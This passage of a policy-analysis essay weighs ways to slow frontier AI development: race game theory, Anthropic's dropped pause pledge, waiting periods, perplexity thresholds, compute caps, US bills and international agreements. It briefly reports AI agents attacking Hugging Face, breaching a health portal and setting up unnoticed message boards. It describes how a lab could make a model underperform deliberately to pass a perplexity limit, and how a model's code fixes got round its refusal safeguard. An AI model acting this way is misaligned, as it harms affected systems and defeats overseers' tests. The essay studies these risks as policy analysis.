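where *q* is the reduction in the chance of disaster, *L* is what a disaster would cost the lab and *d* is the share of the prize it gives up. With *q* at 10% and *d* at 30, it should slow down alone if *L* is above 300. People who think AI might kill everyone, themselves included, should put *L* far higher than that, so on these numbers they should slow down whatever their rivals do.

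Anthropic has in effect argued that *q* may be negative. In February it said that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). If *q* is negative, no value of *L* can justify slowing down alone. The argument is plausible for a long pause by an unusually careful lab, but much weaker when the danger comes from the lab's own agents. For example, OpenAI reduced the risk of another Hugging Face attack by repairing its sandboxes, regardless of what Anthropic or Google did in the meantime.

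A binding agreement changes the payoffs by penalizing labs that race. In the example, a lab always gets 20 more by racing than by slowing down, so if inspectors catch every violation, a penalty of more than 20 makes slowing down the better choice. If they catch only half, the penalty has to be more than 40. With a large enough penalty, both labs slow down and get 40 each.

Labs can sometimes cooperate even without a penalty for racing if they expect to compete for many more rounds. A lab that breaks an understanding gains 20 in the first round, but loses 20 in every later round if its rival responds by racing. Breaking it brings no net gain as long as each round matters at least half as much as the one before. Cooperation stops working if one round could decide the contest, which a lab might expect if it thought AI research was about to start speeding itself up. Cooperation also requires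 labs to notice quickly when a rival starts racing again.

Amodei believes competition can also reward caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the example, the recruits and customers a lab wins by slowing down would have to be worth more than 20 to it. Such a gain is more plausible from embedded evaluators, which OpenAI promised to match within a day, than from a long delay. Amodei also concedes that his strategy works best for the leading lab, and that being ahead accelerates the field. Zvi objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

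### How much lead does six weeks cost?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would nearly halve a three-month lead and put a lab with a one-month lead almost two weeks behind.

The delay looks smaller when measured as lost capability. The best public models have gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points, less than twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The loss from a delay of the same length grows as research speeds up, though. If METR is right that Anthropic now progresses 1.9 times as fast as it did before October 2025, it makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in about 11 weeks then.

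### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

A pause by one American lab does little to help China. If Anthropic pauses, OpenAI and Google keep advancing American AI. The argument that slowing down would help China applies much more to a slowdown by all American labs at once.

How long American labs could slow down without being overtaken depends on the size of their lead. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated an average lag of about three months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the difference between the two estimates shows how hard the lead is to measure.

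If American labs stopped for six weeks, they would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead over Chinese labs, or nearly half of a three-month one. If they instead halved their pace while Chinese labs kept theirs, a seven-month lead would last 14 months and a three-month lead would last six months. Either lead might last longer in practice, because Chinese labs learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to study.

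Amodei's reply is to protect the lead with export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Zvi reports that Amodei supports three bills on export controls: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Controls work slowly because Chinese labs keep the chips they already have, and controls don't prevent the theft of model weights. Anyone who stole a frontier model's weights would have its abilities at once, without needing the chips that trained it. Anthropic's six weeks of security work could therefore protect the American lead better than six more weeks of training.

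Another reply is that both countries share the risk. Winning the race is worth little to a country that can't control what it has built, and an AI system that escaped from an American lab could harm China as well. But if China's leaders don't believe this, an American slowdown would give them the lead and leave much of the danger in place. Shared risk is therefore a better argument for an agreement, which Amodei also wants, than for slowing down alone.

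Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. Even on the smaller estimates of the lead, the fear of losing to China is a weak reason to reject a delay of a few weeks, though it is a strong objection to a pause of a year or more that China does not join.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised to pause even if its rivals did not. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the safeguards models would need at each level of capability. If the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

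Anthropic removed that commitment from version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that promises to slow down whatever its rival does gets nothing in return, because the rival can race without losing the lab's cooperation.

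The old pledge was weaker than it sounded, though, because rivals can hardly rely on a promise that a company can rewrite whenever it likes. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic revised the new policy three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions.

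But a written trigger gave employees and outsiders a commitment they could hold Anthropic to. The November pretraining delay depended on the judgement of the company's leaders, who could have decided to go ahead.

### Why the labs can't simply agree on a pace

Competition law may prevent labs from escaping the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors that agreed to delay their products or train fewer models would look much like a cartel, and their agreement might be illegal even if its purpose were safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members and claimed that the ban protected public safety.

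European law has similar rules. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal standard. AI labs that agreed to pause would also be competitors limiting technical development, although they would be holding back a danger rather than an improvement.

A lab can still legally slow down on its own, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. A court might also accept a narrow safety agreement if its benefits outweighed the harm to competition. But a lab that wrongly expected a court to accept its agreement could face heavy penalties and private claims for three times the damage. That helps explain why Anthropic, in its August post, asked for a "lawful" mechanism and said that pacing across the industry needs government involvement. Congress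 could remove the doubt by exempting agreements that meet stated conditions from antitrust law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of the main American labs did sign a joint commitment, but not one about pace. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page voluntary document whose signatories were President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

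- internal controls on what their models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the others

They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It also has no common testing method or government-appointed auditor (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

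A lab can comply fully with the accord without slowing down, and the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. With access to training records, the auditors could still confirm when a pause began, what continued and when it ended, so that rivals would not have to wait three weeks for the company to tell them. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the controls into law eventually, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). VandeHei and Allen reported that by 2 December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

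## Writing limits on AI development into law

A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it wants. Amodei argues that a single company can endanger the public by breaking its promises, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), so he wants Congress to bind all AI companies by law. Such a law has to specify what triggers the restriction, what it forbids, who judges compliance, and what lifts it.

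| | Amodei's waiting period | OpenAI's capability thresholds | Cap or licence based on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones | A score on perplexity and other tests | A training run above a set number of FLOP |
| What it forbids | Using the model to improve later frontier models | Going past the threshold | Starting the run at all, or without a licence |
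| Who decides | A qualified agency | OpenAI has not said | A licensing agency |
| What lifts it | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency extends the wait | Proof of adequate safeguards | A licence or a higher cap |

A compute cap limits the computing power used to train a model, while OpenAI's thresholds limit how capable the resulting model can be. The waiting period on its own would let a lab build the model and even sell it, but the lab would have to wait before using it to develop a successor.

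### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out an earlier plan, modeled on aircraft regulation. A qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's deployment. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well. This change matters most for research automation, because a lab can speed up its research with a model it never releases.

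Mynavi News and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that still describes the plan in detail, give the November principles as follows:

1. Risk assessment: a lab assesses the risks before it trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, as well as before release. It makes serious incidents public and shares sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Testing and auditing: a government agency, or a private body with a government licence, tests models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, but must follow a defined procedure.
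3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier lab gives outside assessors employee-like access, on the pattern of bank supervision.
4. A speed limit: a lab waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Pacing: an agency sets capability thresholds, with a safety and security standard for each, and can block a model that passes a threshold without meeting the standard.

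The testing and pacing principles both let the government block a model. Under testing and auditing, it would need evidence that the model poses an unacceptable risk, while under pacing it would only have to show that the model had passed a threshold and that the lab had not met the standard. Under pacing, the government could therefore block a model past the threshold that did well on every safety test if the lab kept its weights on poorly secured servers.

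Pacing also requires a measure of capability that would survive a challenge in court. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

Zvi supports mandatory risk assessments and tests but doubts they would force a lab to do much. The major labs already test their models. A company that cared only about the letter of the law could satisfy it with a risk report that revealed little.

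### How much a waiting period would slow research

Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, he calls the wait a promising way to draw the line and compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own trial uses a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

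Suppose a lab needs 120 days to build each model with the previous one's help. It would build 365/120 = 3.0 generations a year. If all work stopped for *W* days after each model, it would build 365/(120 + *W*) a year, or 2.7 with a wait of 14 days, 2.0 with 60 days and 1.7 with 90 days.

But staff could carry on with the older model, as they can during Anthropic's wait. If the new one would make research *u* times faster, *W* days with the old model achieve as much as *W*/*u* days with the new one, so the wait costs

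*W* × (1 − 1/*u*) days

| Wait | Generations a year if work stops | If the new model would double the pace | If the new model would add 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The more new models add to research, the more a 90-day wait would slow the labs. If Amodei has overestimated the effect, the wait would barely slow them, which makes the rule easier to defend while people still disagree about how much AI speeds up its own development.

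The wait would also slow a fast development cycle much more than a slow one. Suppose that agents shortened the cycle to 30 days, and that each model was so much better than the last that the lab could make little progress on the next one without it. With no wait, the lab would produce 12 generations of models a year. A 60-day wait would reduce that to four, and a 90-day wait to three.

Labs could weaken the rule by running projects in parallel. With a 60-day wait, a team that had to stop work during the wait would need 180 days for each model. Two teams that started 90 days apart would give the lab a new model every 90 days, or about four a year, which is more than one team would produce with no wait. Each team would have fewer chips, so the actual gain would be smaller. Legislators could close most of this loophole by limiting how often a lab may start using any new model for research.

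Many small upgrades would be harder to deal with. The wait applies only to a "significantly" more capable model, and the law would have to define "significantly". If it meant five points more than the previous model on a capability index, a lab could release four upgrades of four points each and gain 16 points, roughly a year's progress at the frontier, without waiting. The rule should compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait, so that the second upgrade, eight points ahead, would trigger a new wait.

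Other gaps depend on the wording. If the waiting period starts when training ends, a lab might use an unfinished version of the model for research. It might also have the new model write training data for its successor and claim that the model had done no research. If the lab sells the model during the waiting period, its rivals could use it to improve their own models while the lab's researchers could not. A ban on using the model for any frontier lab's capability research would prevent that, but would require the seller to know what its customers were doing.

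Amodei would probably allow narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work, according to Hot Air, though a regulator would struggle to separate such work from other research. A fixed waiting period also doesn't depend on what researchers find. If they discover on day 59 of a 60-day wait that a model hides its mistakes, the wait still ends the next day unless the agency extends it, so the power to extend the wait may matter more than its initial length.

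### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI addressed its proposal to other labs, but Congress could write the same limits into law, which would also remove the antitrust problem. NDTV Profit describes a series of capability thresholds that a developer could pass only by showing that its safeguards were adequate. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

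This restriction is closer to the real concern than a waiting period, because it ends when the safety problem is solved. But most of the law has yet to be written. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Reuters found similar gaps in Pachocki's essay, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes Australia, 2026). A court can't enforce a requirement to make models "monitorable" until someone defines a pass/fail test for it.

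OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text. If the text has *N* tokens and the model gives the correct ones the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N)/*N*)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The average negative log-probability is 1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI publishes the logarithm, which is 1.04 for this text.

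A lab can forecast this score. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final score from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A lab could therefore tell in advance whether a run would cross a legal limit on the score, though it usually can't make such a forecast for a skill such as hacking.

Because perplexity covers only pretraining, a legal limit based on it can miss what a model learns in RL. Two labs might start with identical pretrained models, and one might then spend a year training its model to find weaknesses in software. That model would be far more dangerous than the other, but it might be no better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone could also push labs to shift spending from pretraining to RL, where the law wouldn't measure their progress. OpenAI's "other evaluations" would have to cover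 that gap, but the company has not specified them.

Pachocki concedes that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, according to Mint's *Explained*. As models approach it, smaller reductions in perplexity will go with larger gains in intelligence. Thresholds set at equal intervals of perplexity would therefore allow bigger and bigger jumps in capability.

Labs also measure perplexity on different texts. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, The Vanguard USA reports, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that different labs' scores are not directly comparable. A regulator could supply its own secret test text, but would still have to watch for labs making their models underperform deliberately. If a lab made its model shift 5% of its probability to random tokens, the logarithm of the model's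 perplexity would rise by about 0.05, for example from 0.66 to 0.71. The lab could then undo the change before using the model.

### Caps and licences based on compute

Compute is much easier to define. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would therefore need

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

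A lab knows how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so a law can require it to apply for a licence in advance. An inspector can also check the application against the number of chips used and how long they ran, without having to judge how intelligent the resulting system is.

A compute threshold goes out of date quickly, however. If software becomes three times more efficient each year, then just over two years later a lab could use 10^26 FLOP to match a model that took 10^27. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same reduction would take one year. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models, but as chips get cheaper, it would also cover more small companies and universities. They could instead raise it to follow the frontier, but would then exempt models they had once considered dangerous.

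A threshold can determine which labs must have their models tested, as in Amodei's June plan, while a cap stops any training run that would exceed it. If compute and software each contribute about half of AI progress, a cap that froze the largest runs at their present size would halve the pace at first. But if agents then doubled the rate of software progress, the pace would return to its old level without larger runs. A cap on training runs is therefore weakest against the kind of acceleration that worries Amodei. A limit on a lab's total research compute would also restrict its experiments and agents, but that compute would be harder to separate from the compute used to serve customers.

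According to Hot Air, Amodei would rather give an agency the power to block particular models than cap compute. An agency could take a lab's better safeguards into account, while a plain cap would treat careful and careless labs alike. But a cap would leave less to officials' judgment, giving them less room to make mistakes or grant favours.

### What existing law covers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it largely exempts research and development before then. A model that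 a lab used only for its own research might fall outside the Act, although one recital suggests that developers of the riskiest models should always have duties under it.

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and RL. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model's evasion of human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of how they assessed those risks, normally every three months. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for Anthropic, valued at about $1.5 trillion.

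SB 53 gives the state no power to stop training or impose a delay. It also leaves companies to write their own frameworks. Zvi says that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with the law but actually uses another, its Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The version the legislature first passed would have banned deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. In June, Amodei described the California and New York laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation, and said Anthropic had helped to pass all three.

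Under SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, the state would license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but developers whose models were certified would gain some protection from lawsuits. Companies would benefit more from a certificate that was easy to get, so the state would have to check the certifiers closely. Amodei opposes this kind of trade in his November essay, saying that complying with AI rules should not protect a company that fails to take reasonable care.

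The public could learn more from these state laws about what labs do with unreleased models, but none of the laws would slow the work down. California's reports on internal use could still become the basis for a waiting period, because a regulator has to know a model exists before it can tell a lab to stop using it.

### The regulator's own power

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is not quite fair, since Amodei asked in his June plan for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and limited the government's power to the four listed risks, though he said little about what the safeguards would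 be.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. Zvi's *AI #173* says the government issued the order because of a way around the safeguards of one of the models, Claude Fable 5. The model refused to attack a server but would fix insecure code, and its repairs showed where the weaknesses were. Zvi writes that older models could easily find the same weaknesses, and that no lab could build a model that was good at repairing code but unable to reveal the code's flaws. The order was still in force a week later.

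Opponents of Amodei's plan can cite this as an example of officials blocking a model on thin evidence, but the government did it with its existing powers over exports and needed no AI safety law. Officials would have less freedom than they had in June under a statute that listed the grounds for blocking a model, required written reasons and gave the company a quick appeal to a court. Such a statute would protect companies only if it also stopped officials from using the older powers to get around it.

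A regulator can also be too weak. Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, as the agency that would set thresholds and block models. ChinaTalk puts CAISI's funding at $10 million. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to work as an evaluator, or $200 million a year from one lab. An agency with so little money would depend on the labs to explain their own models.

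Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggested another option, that a responsible third party should sign off on any decision to improve capabilities rapidly. A third party outside government would limit politicians' involvement, but it would need legal powers of its own to stop a lab that ignored it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks objects that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, for example, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. He also expects delays. In August he called an earlier proposal for pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The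 World* (2026).

The queue for testing could be a serious problem. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If a team needed 30 days to test each model, an agency with two teams would have taken 60 days to test that one company's autumn releases. Allowing labs to release a model once a deadline had passed would shorten the queue, but would also let through models that nobody had finished testing. Testing only models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors would be better, if the agency could identify them.

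The effect on small companies depends on where Congress sets the threshold. Amodei says the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. A Hot Air passage carries an unattributed allegation that Anthropic's sample legislation in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 FLOP, when today's leading models take about 10^27. If the allegation is accurate, the definition would cover models trained with 1% of the compute used at the frontier, and Sacks would have a strong point.

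Congress could exempt small companies by adding a revenue test, as California has done for its strictest duties. But revenue alone is a poor guide to danger, since a start-up with no customers can raise hundreds of millions of dollars and train a powerful model. A test based on either revenue or AI spending would cover such a start-up without covering every company that adapts an existing model. It would still miss some of the danger. According to VandeHei and Allen, AI safety advocates say small models can be risky too, especially when anyone can download and modify them.

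The critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a good reason for a law to keep labs from choosing their own evaluators, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong. A government agency could appoint the evaluators and pay them with a levy on the labs.

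Sacks proposes instead that the labs slow down by themselves and that the courts punish carelessness. In a September post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their companies set the frontier. He argued that the labs have commercial reasons to be careful even without a new approval process, because they face enormous product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and because customers already punish unreliable models.

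Liability gives labs a reason to prevent harm, and unlike an approval process, it doesn't make anyone wait. But it works only if someone can sue and the company can pay. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay at most 15% of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster, so it has too little reason to avoid the other 85%. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Amodei and Zvi therefore want regulation as well as liability. The argument for regulation is weaker for ordinary cyberattacks, where the losses are smaller and victims can sue.

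### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would turn much of California's and New York's approach into federal law. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, labs would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents and the risks of internal use. The government would gain emergency power to shut models down. A full licensing scheme would apply only above very high thresholds for revenue and AI spending.

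The bill would also permanently override state laws in this area. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would enforce it, with no role for CAISI. Zvi had not studied the bill in detail, but he worried that if the Under Secretary chose not to enforce the law, the states could not step in. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* describes an earlier article in which he opposed a 2025 Republican plan to block state regulation of AI for ten years.

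Labs have a fair argument for one national rule, because conflicting state waiting periods could be unworkable for a model that a company trains once and uses everywhere. But that argument justifies overriding state laws only where the federal law sets its own rule. If Congress required only reports, it would have no good reason to stop a state from requiring a wait.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar would go much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced on 4 September, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the ban would be permanent and that Casar describes its aim as banning AI "too powerful for humans to control". A permanent ban needs no rule for lifting it, but the condition that triggers it is harder to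 define. Regulators would have to recognise a model that people can't control before anyone had built it, so in practice they would need to set a limit on capability or compute low enough to leave some margin for error.

Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which may help supporters of stricter rules. But Trump has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of the votes in each house.

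## Designing an international agreement

A law from Congress would bind American labs but not Chinese ones. An international agreement could cover both through containment rules, which set out who may build which AI systems, and under what safeguards, to keep those systems under human control. Proposals for global containment range from a hotline between two governments to a worldwide ban. The table lists the designs from weakest to strongest.

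| Design | Who must join | What they give up | What happens to those outside | Does it reach AI research inside labs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline (US and China, September 2026) | The two governments | Some secrecy about accidents | Nothing | Only after an accident |
| Common tests (Hassabis's standards body) | Frontier labs | Some control over release dates | Nothing, unless governments or customers insist on the tests | Not if the tests come just before release |
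| Shared guardrails (Burnham's Manchester Compact) | G20 members | Unclear until there is a text | Nothing so far | Perhaps, through a duty to keep humans in control |
| Red lines (Global Call, 2025) | All states, above all those with frontier labs | A short list of uses and abilities | Left open | Yes, if the list includes self-improvement |
| Training cap and ban on superintelligence (MIRI's draft treaty, 2025) | The US and China first, then everyone | Frontier training and some research | No chips, sanctions, possibly force | Yes |

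### A hotline for accidents

The hotline is the only design in the table that the US and China have agreed on. On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They nearly match, but the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, while the Chinese one uses "AI".

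Neither statement defines an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country should probably trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would have triggered an alert under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's, because the known damage was small. The channel also doesn't include Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal.

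Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. California's law usually allows 15 days and New York's 72 hours, which is slow for an attack that can spread in an afternoon. A lab also can't report what it hasn't noticed, such as the message boards that OpenAI's agents set up.

According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details can decide whether a hotline works. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how it protects sensitive information.

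A hotline between two governments is inexpensive and could keep one from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It would not slow the automation of AI research, because a lab could double its pace without having an accident to report.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

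Bessent did report one new understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). It extends a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

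Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may already be nearly the most that US-China relations will allow. He said that China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid limits.

### Common tests

Hassabis's proposed standards body would test models before release and might later coordinate a slowdown. It could start work without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty, but a lab that refused to take part would lose nothing unless governments or large customers insisted on the tests.

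Aviation offers a precedent for that kind of pressure. If a country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, the US can refuse its airlines new routes to America. Similarly, a government could refuse to buy AI models that had not passed the tests, or ban their use in hospitals and power stations. Neither measure would put pressure on a lab that planned to keep its best model for its own research.

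To cover research automation, the tests would have to happen before a lab lets a model work on its successor, as in Amodei's November plan. That is much harder to arrange between rival countries. Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so foreigners can already test those models without asking. But test results for an unreleased model would show a competitor how far ahead the lab is.

Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He is the best-known technology figure behind the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles launched on 4 December in front of executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. The principles make developers share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but they are not meant to shape future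 regulation, so they are further from a treaty than Hassabis's own proposal.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of 19 large economies plus the European Union and the African Union, from the US at a summit in Miami in December 2026. Burnham wants the group to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's year in charge. 10 Downing Street gives four guardrails for it:

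1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

American labs already do part of what the second and third guardrails would require, because of California's law and the offers they have made to embedded evaluators. The first guardrail could demand far more, depending on how it is read. Given the AISI directors' doubts about today's safety techniques, a strict reading would stop anyone from building a substantially more capable system for now. Under a loose reading, a lab would comply by employing someone who can switch the model off, even if agents did all the research. Burnham's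 main worry is AI that improves itself without human direction, but none of the four guardrails mentions it or sets a limit on speed.

AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards before the Miami summit. The leaders would then sign the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. A year is quick for diplomacy, but the dangerous agent swarms that Amodei forecast could arrive sooner. If he is right, governments would need interim rules well before the signing.

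#### What the G20 can do

G20 members account for 85% of the world's economic output, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The group has no inspectors and no power to punish, so its agreements work only if members carry them out. When Britain last hosted the summit, in 2009, leaders pledged $1.1 trillion to get the world economy through the financial crisis. Burnham hopes to follow that example, according to a summary of Politico's reporting by the Greek news site Enikos. But every member wanted the 2009 crisis to end, whereas in 2026 the member with the strongest AI labs is proud of its lead and wants to extend it.

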